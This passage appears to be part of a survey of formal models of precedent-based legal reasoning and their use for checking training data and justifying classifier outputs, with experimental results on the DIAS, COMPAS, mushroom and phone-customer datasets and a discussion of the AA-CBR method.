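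A program can find the precedent and list the possible changes to the rule. Bench-Capon and Henderson leave the judge to decide whether one of these grounds for change is strong enough, because that takes an understanding of law and society that their rules don't contain. Judges haven't settled on a test either. *Precedent as Permission* quotes Justice Brett Kavanaugh of the United States Supreme Court, who called the Court's approach to precedent a "muddle".

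## Drug-stop cases: reasoning from precedents that conflict

In the United States, police may prolong a car stop to look for drugs only if they have reasonable suspicion. Courts judge this from all the circumstances together, and their decisions sometimes conflict. Morello and Ciabattoni's *A Bayesian View of the Result Model* describes cases in which a court found suspicion although the only factor was that the vehicle's contents suggested drugs. In other cases, the court found no suspicion even though that factor and several more favored the police. By a fortiori reasoning, these decisions contradict each other. Court rank and date can resolve such conflicts, as in the model by Di Florio and colleagues, but the collection that contains these cases has no dates.

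### Adding no new conflict

Horty's original definition gives later courts no guidance once a single pair of precedents conflicts, because no new decision can make the case base consistent again. Canavotto develops a weaker rule, which Horty had sketched, that forbids a decision from adding any *new* inconsistency.

Write inc(Γ) for the set of inconsistencies in a case base Γ, the pairs of opposing reasons that it ranks both ways. The court may decide a case for side s because of reason R if

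inc(Γ ∪ {the new decision}) ⊆ inc(Γ).

In a consistent case base inc(Γ) is empty, and the rule is then the same as Horty's.

In Canavotto's example, people who moved abroad only a month ago want to change their fiscal domicile. The short stay and keeping a house in the home country count against a change, while a permanent job and a bank account abroad count in favor.

- **Mr. A** had a short stay and a job. The court found no change, because of the short stay.
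- **Mrs. B** had a short stay, a job and a bank account. The court found a change, because of the job.
- **Mr. C**, whose case is undecided, has a short stay, a house and a job.

The first decision ranks the short stay above the job, and the second ranks them the other way around. The court must still decide against Mr. C. His only reason is the job, so a judgment for him would rank the job above the short stay and the house together. Mr. A's case already implies the opposite ranking, since the short stay alone was enough there. Mrs. B had no house, so her case doesn't rank the job above the two together, and a judgment for Mr. C would create a new conflict. A judgment against him adds only rankings that Mr. A's case already implies.

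If Mr. C had also opened a bank account, the court could decide either way, but only for certain reasons. It could find a change because of the bank account, with or without the job, but not because of the job alone. It could decline to find one because of the house, with or without the short stay, but not because of the short stay alone.

The problem also arises outside the courts. In a chapter of *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues, 2023), Canavotto points out that some AI methods treat training data as precedents and such data are typically inconsistent.

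### Why the court always has a way to decide

Canavotto proves that the new rule always permits at least one decision, so a court is never required to decide for both sides. She calls a precedent a *defeater* of a possible decision if it has the opposite outcome and the facts of each case include the reason for the other decision. A *supporter* is a precedent with the same outcome whose reason is part of the new reason and whose facts include every opposing factor in the new case. The rule forbids a decision exactly when the decision has a defeater and no supporter. Mr. A's case is a defeater of a judgment for Mr. C, and Mrs. B's case is not a supporter because Mr. C's house is an opposing factor that her case lacked.

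Suppose the rule forbids a court to find a change of domicile even if it cites every factor in favor of one. That decision must have a defeater, a precedent in which a court found no change. The new case contains that precedent's reason, and every factor for a change in the new case was also present in the precedent. These two conditions also make the precedent a supporter of a "no change" decision that cites every factor against a change, so the court may make that decision.

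We can restate the rule using Prakken's test of relevant differences. An outcome is forced if at least one precedent for it has no relevant differences from the new case, and no precedent for the other side passes the same test. If precedents on both sides pass, the case is open.

A conflict therefore affects only the cases that both precedents reach, whereas in Broughton's model a single act of disobedience could stop every precedent from binding. In the cases that both precedents reach, though, the next court is free to decide either way, even if a hundred courts have decided one way on the same facts and only one has decided the other way.

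For such cases, Canavotto suggests treating one decision as better than another if it has fewer defeaters and at least as many supporters. In her example, two precedents for the plaintiff and one for the defendant apply. A judgment for the plaintiff contradicts one precedent and a judgment for the defendant contradicts two, so the plaintiff has the better claim. She leaves open what a court should do when some reasons for the plaintiff are better than the defendant's and others are worse.

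Checking the rule is also practical. Comparing every pair of opposing reasons would take about 67 million comparisons with CATO's 26 factors, and each further factor would double that number. With defeaters and supporters, a court needs at most two comparisons per precedent, or 296 for CATO's 148 cases.

### Explaining the result to Mr. C

Mr. C may reasonably ask why he lost when Mrs. B won with the same job and an equally short stay. Fungwacharakorn, Bourgne and Satoh (2025), in *An Argumentative Explanation Framework for Generalized Reason Model with Inconsistent Precedents*, construct an answer as an argumentation framework. Each argument considers some of the facts, together with a largest possible part of the case base that gives a clear answer on them. An argument attacks another if it takes more facts into account and reaches the opposite outcome, provided that no argument for its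 own side does so with fewer added facts. One exchange about Mr. C runs as follows:

1. He was abroad for only a month, so there is no change.
2. He also had a permanent job there, so by Mrs. B's case there is a change.
3. He also kept a house at home, so by Mr. A's case there is no change.

The third argument uses all the facts, so nothing can attack it, and it defends the first. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues prove that an outcome is forced exactly when the grounded extension is nonempty and consists of all the arguments for that outcome and no others.

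As the exchange shows, the house settled the dispute. But the second step is weaker than it sounds. With only a short stay and a job, Mr. C's case would match both precedents, so the court could decide either way. The framework does not yet explain cases that stay open.

### Measuring conflict

The most direct measure of conflict is the number of clashing pairs in inc(Γ), but it depends heavily on how many factors the cases contain. The decisions about Mr. A and Mrs. B produce one clashing pair. If Mr. A had also held a foreign bank account and owned a car registered abroad, and Mrs. B had kept a house, the same decisions for the same reasons would produce eight.

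We could instead count the cases that conflict with at least one other case. Suppose 99 courts found suspicion on some set of facts and one court found none on identical facts. All 100 cases would count, making the case base completely inconsistent by this measure, even though deleting one case would make it consistent. Peters, Bex and Prakken (2023), in *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation*, measure inconsistency by the fewest deletions that restore consistency, mostly on data from outside the law.

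Deleting cases throws information away, and the deleted decision may have been the correct one. Peters and colleagues therefore keep every case and give each precedent a score for its *authoritativeness*. Take all the cases to which a precedent applies a fortiori, including itself. If a of them came out its way and d came out the other way, its relative authoritativeness is

a / (a + d).

In the example, each of the 99 precedents scores 0.99 and the odd one scores 0.01. A precedent that applies to no other case scores 1, which is too high for an untested decision. Peters and colleagues also try dividing a by the size of the whole case base, which gives higher scores to precedents supported by many cases, and they combine the two scores.

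### Testing on 201 traffic stops

In *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge*, Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray compared several ways of predicting outcomes from conflicting precedents. They used 201 opinions from DIAS, the Drug-Interdiction Auto-Stop dataset. For each opinion, annotators had recorded which factors the court considered, such as nervous behavior or a refusal to consent, and whether it found reasonable suspicion. Courts found reasonable suspicion in about 62 percent of the cases.

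All 18 factors favor the police, which simplifies the result model. If the court found suspicion in a precedent, that precedent applies to any new case that has all of the precedent's factors. If the court found no suspicion, the precedent applies to any new case that has no factors beyond those in the precedent.

The simplest method, strict agreement, gives a result only if at least one precedent applies and all the applicable precedents support the same outcome. It applies Canavotto's rule to the result model. A second method follows the majority of the applicable precedents, and a third counts each precedent's vote with a probability that depends on its record. The fourth, the Log-Odds Precedent Aggregator (LOPA), weighs the precedents by their records. For comparison, Morello and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard machine learning method that combines many decision trees.

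They split the cases at random 30 times, each time training on 80 percent and testing on the rest. Their measure, macro-F1, scores each outcome by combining the share of predictions of that outcome that were right with the share of its actual instances that the method found. It then averages the scores for the two outcomes, so a method can't do well just by always guessing "suspicion". For the last column, they filled in "suspicion" wherever a method gave no answer.

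| Method | Cases answered | Macro-F1 on answered cases | Macro-F1 on all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict agreement | 68.7% | 0.841 | 0.733 |
| Majority of precedents | 82.9% | 0.786 | 0.751 |
| Probabilistic votes | 85.9% | 0.780 | 0.750 |
| LOPA | 85.9% | 0.783 | 0.754 |
| Random forest | 100% | 0.740 | 0.740 |

The second column shows how often the precedents conflict. LOPA gives a result whenever at least one precedent applies, so no precedent applied in the roughly 14 percent of test cases where it gave none. In another 17 percent, precedents applied on both sides. In the remaining 69 percent, all the applicable precedents agreed, but the courts did not always follow them, as shown by strict agreement's score of less than 1.

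The differences in the last column are small. Each test set had only about 40 opinions, so LOPA's lead over the random forest is at most about one opinion per test set, and its lead over a simple majority is even smaller. The result is better evidence that precedents can predict outcomes as well as a random forest than that LOPA is the best way to use them. That is still useful, because a lawyer can look up the precedents behind a prediction and dispute them.

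### How LOPA weighs precedents

LOPA first counts how often courts in the training data agreed with each precedent when it applied and how often they didn't. The average reliability estimated from these counts equals the precedent's relative authoritativeness. LOPA also tracks the uncertainty of that estimate, so it treats a precedent that courts followed in 3 out of 4 cases differently from one they followed in 75 out of 100.

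For a new case, LOPA finds the applicable precedents and removes redundant ones. If two precedents found suspicion and one has all the other's factors and more, LOPA keeps the one with more factors, since it is closer to the new case. If both found no suspicion, it keeps the one with fewer factors. This leaves an average of 2.5 precedents per decision, compared with 6.1 for the method with probabilistic votes.

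LOPA then adds up the evidence as log-odds. Let θ be the reliability of a precedent, K the number of precedents left, and B the log-odds of suspicion in the training data as a whole, which is ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49. The score for suspicion is

(1 − K)·B + Σ ln(θ/(1 − θ)) − Σ ln(θ/(1 − θ)),

where the first sum covers precedents that found suspicion and the second covers those that didn't. The term with B is a correction. Each precedent's reliability already reflects the fact that courts usually find suspicion, and without the correction LOPA would count that fact once for every precedent. A positive score means that suspicion is more likely than not.

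Suppose two precedents that found suspicion each have a reliability of 0.7, and one that found none has a reliability of 0.9. A majority vote favors suspicion by two to one. Adding up the reliabilities also favors it, by 1.4 to 0.9. Under LOPA, the odds of suspicion are (0.7/0.3)² ÷ (0.9/0.1), or about 0.6, and the correction lowers them to about 0.23. The probability of suspicion is then only 19 percent. (LOPA actually repeats this calculation with many values of θ drawn at random from the range that the record supports, and averages the results.)

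One of the real cases works in the same way. The driver was nervous, refused consent and gave suspicious or inconsistent answers, and the annotators also marked a factor called "other". Two precedents with some of these factors supported finding suspicion, while one with exactly the same four factors supported finding none. LOPA dropped one of the first two as redundant and gave the exact match more weight than the remaining one. It correctly predicted that the court would find no suspicion, whereas a majority vote predicted that it would.

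When Morello and colleagues had LOPA answer only the cases in which its probabilities showed more confidence, its macro-F1 generally rose. LOPA dropped some cases in which all the precedents agreed and kept some in which they conflicted. A strong precedent opposed by a weak one can be better evidence than a weak precedent alone.

But reliability is a doubtful measure of whether a precedent *binds*. If courts keep disregarding a binding decision, its score falls even though they still have a duty to follow it. The lack of dates makes this worse, because a precedent's record can include cases that came before it.

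### Conflict that comes from the factors

Some of the contradictions in DIAS may come from the way the factors describe the cases. When Morello and Ciabattoni went back to the descriptions behind "vehicle contents suggest drugs", they saw that the factor stood for strong signs, such as a strong smell of marijuana or white powder visible on the driver, in cases where the court found suspicion, and for a faint odor or syringes where it found none. Splitting the factor in two, or replacing it with a dimension for the strength of the signs, would probably remove the contradiction. The factor "other" is a more obvious risk, since it can cover facts that have nothing in common.

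The one-sided list makes such problems worse. If the driver had a convincing innocent explanation, no factor records it, so a court that relied on the explanation appears to have contradicted earlier decisions. And without factors for the driver, a later court has nothing new to cite to distinguish a precedent that found suspicion. A precedent with a single factor therefore applies to every case that has this factor, which is half of all the fact situations possible with 18 factors, and precedents that apply to so many cases are bound to conflict more often. With CATO's 13 factors for each side, a precedent with one factor for the plaintiff and none for the defendant would apply to only one fact situation in 16,384.

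Better factors would not remove every conflict. Morello and Ciabattoni note that conflicts also arise because judges have different priorities, and because a single judge may decide a borderline case one way today and the other way next year. They expect the same difficulties for a robot that learns how to behave from its users' answers to questionnaires about sample situations. A badly defined factor needs to be redefined, a disagreement between users needs to be settled by someone with the authority to do so, and a borderline case may be one that the robot can properly decide either way. All three lower a reliability score in the same way, so the score can't be used to distinguish them.

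## Training data as precedents: checking data and explaining classifiers

Developers usually train a classifier on a table in which each row lists the features of one example and its correct label, such as a customer's phone contract and whether the customer later left. A row resembles a precedent, with the features as the fact situation and the label as the outcome. If we treat the table as a case base, we can check whether the examples contradict each other and whether they force the label that the classifier gives a new input.

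Labels seldom come with reasons, so researchers use the result model with dimensions, in which a precedent forces a result only if the new case is at least as strong for that result on every feature. Each feature therefore needs a direction. For instance, someone has to decide whether a higher monthly bill makes a customer more likely to leave or to stay.

### Building an argument for a prediction

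Prakken and Ratsma (2022), in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, developed a method that constructs an argument for a classifier's output from the training examples. Unlike a court, the method starts with the outcome and searches for support. It uses the training data and the output, but doesn't require access to the classifier's inner workings.

In a variant of an example from Peters and colleagues, receiving gifts, attending an event and logging in frequently favor staying with the phone company, while having an expensive plan favors leaving.

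| Customer | Gift | Attended event | Logins | Expensive plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Yes | Yes | 3 | No | Stayed |
| Bob | Yes | No | 1 | Yes | Left |
| Charlie | No | Yes | 5 | No | Predicted to stay |

The proponent of the prediction that Charlie will stay cites Alice, who stayed. The opponent can distinguish Alice's case because Charlie, unlike Alice, received no gift. The proponent replies that Charlie's extra logins compensate for the missing gift. The opponent can also cite Bob as a counterexample. The proponent then answers that, given this compensation, Alice would have stayed even with Charlie's values for gifts and logins. That altered case has no relevant differences from Charlie's, so it would force the prediction.

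The explanation consists of the proponent's replies to everything the opponent can say. It amounts to the claim that if two extra logins make up for a missing gift, Alice's case forces the prediction. A user who rejects the condition has a reason to doubt the prediction. Prakken and Ratsma treat F1, the open trade secret case, in the same way. CATO's replies to the defendant's distinctions become the conditions under which c1 forces a win for the plaintiff.

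If Charlie had logged in only three times, he would not be better than Alice on any feature. The proponent could then only claim that the missing gift doesn't matter, which Prakken and Ratsma call an empty compensation. Because they allow this move, the proponent can win an argument for any output, as long as there is an example to cite. Even if the examples force the opposite label, the method still produces an argument, which shows that accepting the output would make the case base inconsistent.

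### Customers, mushrooms and applicants

Prakken and Ratsma tried the method on 7,032 customers of a fictional phone company, 8,124 descriptions of edible and poisonous mushrooms, and 500 applicants to master's programs. They set each feature's direction by the sign of its Pearson correlation with the label, positive if the two tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. They used each example once as the focus case, with the rest as precedents.

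Some other example forced the correct label for 99.8 percent of the mushrooms, 92 percent of the applicants and 91.5 percent of the customers. But some other example forced the wrong label for 1.2 percent of the mushrooms, 20.2 percent of the applicants and 51.6 percent of the customers. The precedents therefore forced both labels for at least 43 percent of the customers. Fairly few exceptional examples caused these conflicts, since deleting 11.4 percent of the customers would have made the rest consistent.

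The choice of precedent is also somewhat arbitrary. The proponent must cite a "best" precedent, which means no other example with the same label has only some of its relevant differences. On average, 77 examples qualified for a customer and 106 for an applicant.

Prakken and Ratsma then used predictions from real classifiers. On the admissions data, precedents forced 95 percent of the correct predictions and 69 percent of the wrong ones, so being forced by a precedent was some evidence that a prediction was correct. On the full customer data, the figures were 97 and 94 percent, so being forced was almost no evidence of correctness.

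Conflict among the precedents looks like a better warning sign. The best classifier for the customer data had an F1 score of 0.89 on consistent examples and 0.72 on inconsistent ones, and Prakken and Ratsma suggest telling users whether an example is consistent. But an example counts as inconsistent if the precedents force the opposite of its *true* label, and nobody knows that label at prediction time. A user could only check whether the precedents force both labels.

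### Landmark cases

In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) repeated these experiments and added larger datasets. They call an example a landmark case if no other example forces its label. Once duplicates are removed, the landmarks alone force every label that the whole case base forces. If an example forces a new case's label but is not a landmark, then some other example forces that example's label, and therefore the new case's label too. Because the case base is finite, tracing this back eventually leads to a landmark.

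Someone who wants to know what a dataset requires can therefore read only its landmarks. The mushroom data has just 23.

### Choosing the direction of a feature

Pearson correlation works badly for features with unordered categories, because a rare category always has a correlation near zero. In a dataset on reoffending, 28 percent of the people recorded as Asian and 40 percent of those recorded as Caucasian reoffended. Only 0.4 percent of the people were recorded as Asian, however, so ordering the categories by correlation ranked Caucasian people as the least likely to reoffend. (The results below leave race out.)

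Van Woerkom and colleagues prefer logistic regression, which estimates the effects of all features together. The table compares the two methods. "Consistent" is the share of examples for which no other example forces the opposite label, and "forced" is the share of examples that are not landmarks.

| Dataset | Examples | Pearson: consistent | Pearson: forced | Logistic: consistent | Logistic: forced |
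|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 98.8% | 99.7% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Customers | 7,010 | 59.2% | 82.0% | 95.6% | 14.3% |
| Applicants | 500 | 80.2% | 91.8% | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Dutch tort law | 1,024 | 98.6% | 98.2% | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| Welfare claims | 99,988 | 71.1% | 99.4% | 48.5% | 99.5% |
| Reoffending | 5,873 | 8.1% | 98.5% | 8.1% | 98.5% |

Consistency alone is a poor test of the directions, because a case base in which no example forces another is perfectly consistent but useless as a source of precedents. Van Woerkom and colleagues take the rise in consistency for the customers, from 59.2 to 95.6 percent, as a sign that logistic regression gives better directions. But with the new directions the share of forced customers fell from 82 to 14.3 percent, which means that most customers are no longer comparable with any other customer who has the same label.

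### What breaks consistency

The reoffending data comes from a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial program used in the United States to estimate the risk that someone will reoffend. Van Woerkom and colleagues describe each person by age, sex, seriousness of the charge, previous offenses, and days in jail and in custody. The label records whether the person reoffended within two years.

Two people contradict 4,061 of the 5,400 inconsistent examples. A 23-year-old man with a felony charge and 11 previous offenses did not reoffend. By a fortiori reasoning, nobody whose record is at least as favorable on every feature should reoffend either, but 1,765 such people did. A 49-year-old woman with a misdemeanor charge and no previous offenses did reoffend, and she conflicts with 2,296 people who did not.

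Van Woerkom and colleagues explain that reoffending does not follow precedent, since one person's behavior sets no standard for the next. To test this, they kept only age and previous offenses and relabeled the data with a rule that predicts reoffending for everyone aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offenses, and for anyone with more than three. All 907 remaining examples were consistent, and six were landmarks. Consistency was guaranteed, because under the rule being younger or having more previous offenses never leads to a more favorable prediction. *A case-based-reasoning analysis of the COMPAS dataset* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) provides a more informative test by examining COMPAS's own risk scores and supervision recommendations.

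Whether the labels record decisions can't fully explain how consistent a dataset is, though. The mushroom data is almost entirely consistent, even though nobody decides that a mushroom is poisonous. A mushroom's recorded features largely determine whether it is poisonous, while the features in the COMPAS data leave out most of what determines whether someone reoffends.

The welfare data causes trouble because one feature, distance to the hospital, has no fixed direction. The data describes claims for a fictional benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in the hospital. The hospital must be nearby if the spouse is an inpatient and far away if the spouse is an outpatient, so a greater distance helps some claimants and hurts others. Both statistical methods gave distance a coefficient near zero, but with opposite signs, and this chance difference explains the gap between 71.1 and 48.5 percent.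 In a smaller version of the data, a single rejected claimant contradicted every successful one.

When van Woerkom and colleagues removed distance, type of patient and sex, and adjusted the rule to match, every example was consistent. They could have kept sex, because it affects only the pension age and a woman qualifies at any age at which a man does. They could also have kept distance and type of patient by combining them into one feature, "the hospital is at the required distance".

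Peters and colleagues point out that people who label data also make mistakes and disagree with each other. Their method handles such conflicts by preferring precedents with high authoritativeness scores.

### Which classifiers fit a consistent case base

A case base is consistent exactly when a certain kind of classifier could have produced all its decisions. Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*. The classifier takes a set of factors and outputs "plaintiff", "defendant" or "?", where "?" means that either side may win. It must meet two conditions:

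- It gives an output for every possible set of factors.
- If it outputs a win for one side, it still does so when we add factors for that side or remove factors against it.

The second condition, called two-way monotonicity, is a fortiori reasoning stated as a property of a classifier.

In the result model, the classifier must give each precedent's outcome on that precedent's facts. In the reason model, it must give the same outcome even if we remove every factor that favors the winner but isn't part of the court's reason.

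If the case base is consistent, we can build a suitable classifier that outputs the forced outcome where there is one and "?" everywhere else. Suppose instead that two precedents contradict each other, so that the facts of each include the other's reason. Consider a case that contains only the two reasons. It has the first precedent's reason and no opposing factor that the first precedent lacked, so the classifier must output the first precedent's outcome. By the same argument, it must also output the second precedent's outcome, which is impossible.

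Replacing every "?" with "defendant", or every "?" with "plaintiff", turns this into a Boolean classifier, which has only two outputs. Both versions remain monotone. With c1 and c2 as the precedents under the result model, the two classifiers agree on the 12 forced fact situations and disagree on the 52 open ones. An outcome is therefore forced exactly when every monotone Boolean classifier that fits the precedents produces it.

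Van Woerkom and colleagues call a case base complete if it forces an outcome for every fact situation. If it is also consistent, only one monotone classifier fits it. They completed the reduced welfare data by repeatedly using a logic solver to find an open case, labeling the case with the rule and adding it. The process ended with 19 landmarks. It would never end for the data on age and previous offenses if both numbers had no upper limit. One could always describe a person older than everyone labeled as a reoffender, with more previous offenses than everyone labeled otherwise, and no example would force either label for that person.

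### Does a precedent explain the classifier?

Suppose a bank's classifier rejects a loan applicant because of the neighborhood she lives in. The training data contains a rejected applicant from the same neighborhood who had a higher income, fewer debts and no other disadvantage. That precedent forces the new rejection, even if the classifier ignored income and debts. The argument from precedent therefore shows that the rejection fits the data, but it doesn't show how the classifier reached its decision.

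Prakken and Ratsma accept this. Their method shows how a different, more understandable model can justify the output, and under what assumptions. Peters and colleagues use the word "justification" for explanations of this kind, produced without access to the classifier.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes a related criticism of separate explanation models. A model as accurate as the classifier could replace the classifier, while a less accurate one may lead people to reject correct predictions. Rudin therefore recommends classifiers that people can understand directly, at least for important decisions. Prakken and Ratsma reply that their method makes no predictions of its own, since it constructs arguments for whatever the classifier outputs.

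This answers Rudin's criticism but makes the original objection more serious. If the method can justify every output, the existence of a justification is no evidence that the output is right. Only the assumptions in the justification are informative, and a forced output needs none beyond the data and the feature directions. On the customer data, 94 percent of the wrong predictions were forced. Prakken and Ratsma also did not test whether users understand the arguments or notice doubtful assumptions.

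The result on monotone classifiers shows that a classifier must give every forced output, whatever its inner workings, if it is monotone in the chosen directions and reproduces its training labels. Precedents therefore do reveal something about such a classifier, but few developers check either condition.

Using a classifier's earlier predictions as precedents can bring the justification closer to the classifier. Peters and colleagues propose this when the training data is unavailable. A conflict between two such precedents proves that the classifier is not monotone in the chosen directions. Van Woerkom and colleagues similarly suggest taking the feature directions from the classifier instead of the data.

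*An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, 2026) also restricts which features can compensate for which. It uses SHAP, a standard score of how much each feature contributes to a classifier's outputs. In the simpler of its two versions, one set of features can compensate for another only if the first set's total score is more than three times as high as the second's. In the phone company example, Charlie's logins could make up for the missing gift only if the score for logins was more than three times as high as the score for the gift.

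They drop the empty compensation as well, because in this paper the method is itself the classifier and does not have to justify a given output. As a result, some cases have no justified label. The same restriction would be useful when justifying another classifier's outputs, because users would have a reason to look more closely at any output for which the method finds no argument.

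## Abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning: past cases as a classifier

Kristijonas Čyras, Ken Satoh and Francesca Toni proposed abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning (AA-CBR) in 2016. It labels every input, unlike the classifier that Peters and colleagues built from case-based argumentation, which left some inputs without a justified label. AA-CBR turns the past cases and the new case into an argumentation framework and takes the answer from the grounded extension. Someone has to choose a default outcome in advance, which is the answer when no past case is relevant.

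### How the cases attack each other

Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, restate the original definition before having language models apply it to plain text. A past case is a set of features with one of two outcomes, and the default is a case with no features. One case attacks another if:

- their outcomes differ,
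- the attacker has all the other case's features and at least one more, and
- no past case with the attacker's outcome lies strictly between the two.

The new case attacks every past case that has a feature the new case lacks, which removes those past cases as irrelevant. The system predicts the default outcome if the default case is in the grounded extension, and the other outcome if it is not.

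Paulino-Passos and Toni (2021), in *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)*, illustrate this with a toy criminal court. The default is "not guilty", and the only past case is a conviction with the single feature "killing". A new defendant killed in self-defense. The conviction attacks the default and nothing attacks the conviction, so the system predicts "guilty". Self-defense does not yet affect the prediction, because no past case contains it.

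Suppose the court acquits anyway. The case base then contains an acquittal with the features "killing" and "self-defense". For the next defendant who kills in self-defense, this acquittal attacks the conviction and so defends the default, which changes the prediction to "not guilty".

A relevant past case is "nearest" if no other relevant case has all its features and more. Paulino-Passos and Toni prove in *Cautious Monotonicity in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (2020) that when all the nearest cases agree, the system predicts their outcome, provided that no two past cases have identical features and opposite outcomes. Suppose the nearest cases are all convictions. Every relevant acquittal has fewer features than one of them, so some relevant conviction attacks it. Only another acquittal could defeat that conviction, and a relevant conviction attacks that acquittal too,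 so no acquittal enters the grounded extension. If the nearest cases are all acquittals, the same reasoning shows that no conviction enters it, and the default survives.

### No sides and no open cases

AA-CBR doesn't record which side a feature favors, so it can produce results that a fortiori reasoning forbids. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues illustrate this with two past credit card applications. The bank rejected an applicant with a limited credit history. It approved another who had a limited credit history and an insufficient income, but also a long and stable employment history.

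Suppose a third applicant has the limited credit history and the long employment, but earns enough. This applicant is better placed than the one the bank approved, so both of Horty's models force an approval. AA-CBR predicts a rejection, whichever default we choose. The new applicant lacks the feature "insufficient income", so AA-CBR treats the past approval as irrelevant, and only the past rejection remains.

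Paulino-Passos and Toni avoid this problem by entering each precedent many times, combining all the winner's factors with every subset of the loser's. The approval becomes four cases, one of which matches the third applicant exactly. A precedent with *k* opposing factors becomes 2ᵏ cases, or 8,192 if those factors are all 13 that CATO has for one side. They offer this as an illustration, not a practical representation.

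The translation still doesn't leave any case open. F1, the trade secret dispute with bribery, security measures, reverse-engineerability and disclosure, is open in Horty's models. In AA-CBR, every version of c1 contains deception and every version of c2 contains availability elsewhere. F1 has neither, so it gets the default outcome, whether that is "plaintiff wins" or "defendant wins".

A default can reasonably fill such a gap. The presumption of innocence is one such default, and a rule about who bears the burden of proof could supply another. But a reader can't tell from the prediction alone whether a past case supports it or whether nobody has decided a similar case.

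In return, the method can handle features that have no fixed direction. *Preference-Based Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning (with Appendix)* (Gould, Paulino-Passos and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of blood pressure, which can be too high or too low. Distance to the hospital, which spoiled the result model's consistency on the welfare data, is another such feature.

### When a predicted decision changes the next one

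If a court decides a case as the system predicted, one might expect the system's other predictions to stay the same. Logicians call this property cautious monotonicity. If a case base D yields the predictions a and b, then D with a added should still yield b. Adding a cautiously monotonic classifier's own predictions to its training data never changes what it predicts.

AA-CBR lacks this property. Paulino-Passos and Toni show this by adding defamation to the toy court. The past cases are now:

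- killing: guilty
- killing, self-defense: not guilty
- defamation: guilty
- defamation, true statement: not guilty

The first new defendant killed in self-defense and defamed someone. The acquittal for self-defense counters the killing conviction, but nothing counters the defamation conviction, so the system predicts "guilty". The second defendant did the same, but the statement was true. Both convictions are now countered, so the system predicts "not guilty".

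Suppose the court tries the first defendant before the second and convicts, as predicted. The new conviction has all the features of the self-defense acquittal and one more, so it attacks that acquittal. This revives the old killing conviction and changes the prediction for the second defendant to "guilty", even though the first defendant's conviction had nothing to do with the killing. The problem arises partly because the model records one outcome for two separate charges. A model that treated the charges as separate issues, as Issue-Based Prediction does, would avoid it.

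The same thing can happen with real precedents. Paulino-Passos and Toni take a collection of 32 trade secret cases and construct two new disputes that differ only in one extra factor for the defendant. AA-CBR predicts that the plaintiff wins the first and loses the second. Once the first is added to the case base as a win for the plaintiff, AA-CBR predicts that the plaintiff wins the second too. A lawyer with both cases could therefore get a favorable prediction by choosing which to bring first.

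Their remedy is a "cumulative" version that leaves out unsurprising cases. It starts with the default alone and works through the past cases from the least specific to the most specific, adding a case only if the framework built so far predicts the wrong outcome for it. In the toy court, all four original cases are surprising and go in. The first defendant's conviction is unsurprising, so it stays out, and the prediction for the second defendant doesn't change. Paulino-Passos and Toni prove that this version is always cautiously monotonic.

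It is less clear whether courts should work this way. In the result model, a decision in a case that was already forced adds nothing, but a decision in an open case makes new law even if everyone expected it. AA-CBR doesn't separate the two, so the cumulative version also discards decisions that a court was free to make differently. In the trade secret example, the problem seems to be that the first decision applies too broadly. Under Horty's models, the defendant's extra factor would let a court distinguish that decision.

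### Contradictory cases

Suppose the toy court has convicted one person and acquitted another, and "killing" is the only recorded feature of both cases. The two cases attack each other, so neither enters the grounded extension. The conviction also attacks the default, and no accepted case defends the default, so it stays out too. The system therefore predicts "guilty", even though the conviction is not in the grounded extension.

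The cumulative version keeps only the surprising case of such a pair, which is the conviction when the default is "not guilty". The prediction is still "guilty", but now an accepted case supports it. The number of cases on each side does not affect this choice, so one conviction would prevail over 99 acquittals with the same features.

Keeping contradictory cases can reduce accuracy. Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023), in *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*, compared three ways of treating such cases: keeping them all, deleting them all, and giving each set of features its most common outcome. On 2,000 simulated welfare claims, the cumulative version was right 82.9 percent of the time when it kept the contradictions and 99.6 percent when it used the most common outcome. The ordinary version was right 99.3 and 99.5 percent of the time, respectively. On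 the COMPAS data about reoffending, using the most common outcome raised both versions' average accuracy by more than ten percentage points. The cumulative version's tolerance for noise guarantees that some accepted case supports each departure from the default, but it doesn't guarantee greater accuracy.

### Accuracy

AA-CBR needs features that are either present or absent. For the welfare and reoffending data, Paulino-Passos and Toni took these features from a decision tree, a standard classifier that sorts cases using a series of yes-or-no questions such as "aged 21 or under?". Each question became a feature. AA-CBR then performed about as well as decision trees, but the useful questions had already been selected by training the tree.

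| Data | Version of AA-CBR | Accuracy | Standard classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare claims | Cumulative | 99.6% | Decision tree: 99.6% |
| Reoffending | Ordinary or cumulative | 66.3% | Decision tree: 67.5% |
| Brain tumor progression | Ordinary | 72% | Decision tree: 72% |
| Brain tumor progression | Preferences | 78% | Decision tree: 72% |
| Brain tumor grade | Ordinary | 67% | Neural network: 85% |
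| Brain tumor grade | Learned weights | 86% | Neural network: 85% |
| Mushrooms | Ordinary | 48% | Neural network: 99% |
| Mushrooms | Learned weights | 98% | Neural network: 99% |

In 2019, Čyras and colleagues applied a version with "stages", which record how far the process had advanced in each case, to bills in the UK Parliament. Paulino-Passos and Toni's 2020 paper describes it as useful for predicting and explaining which bills pass. If two cases have the same features but the outcome changed at a later stage, the later case attacks the earlier one, because the stage stands in for unrecorded facts. Gould and colleagues found that, in this version, a past case can match the new case in every feature and stage and still fail to determine the prediction, because an irrelevant case blocks its attack.

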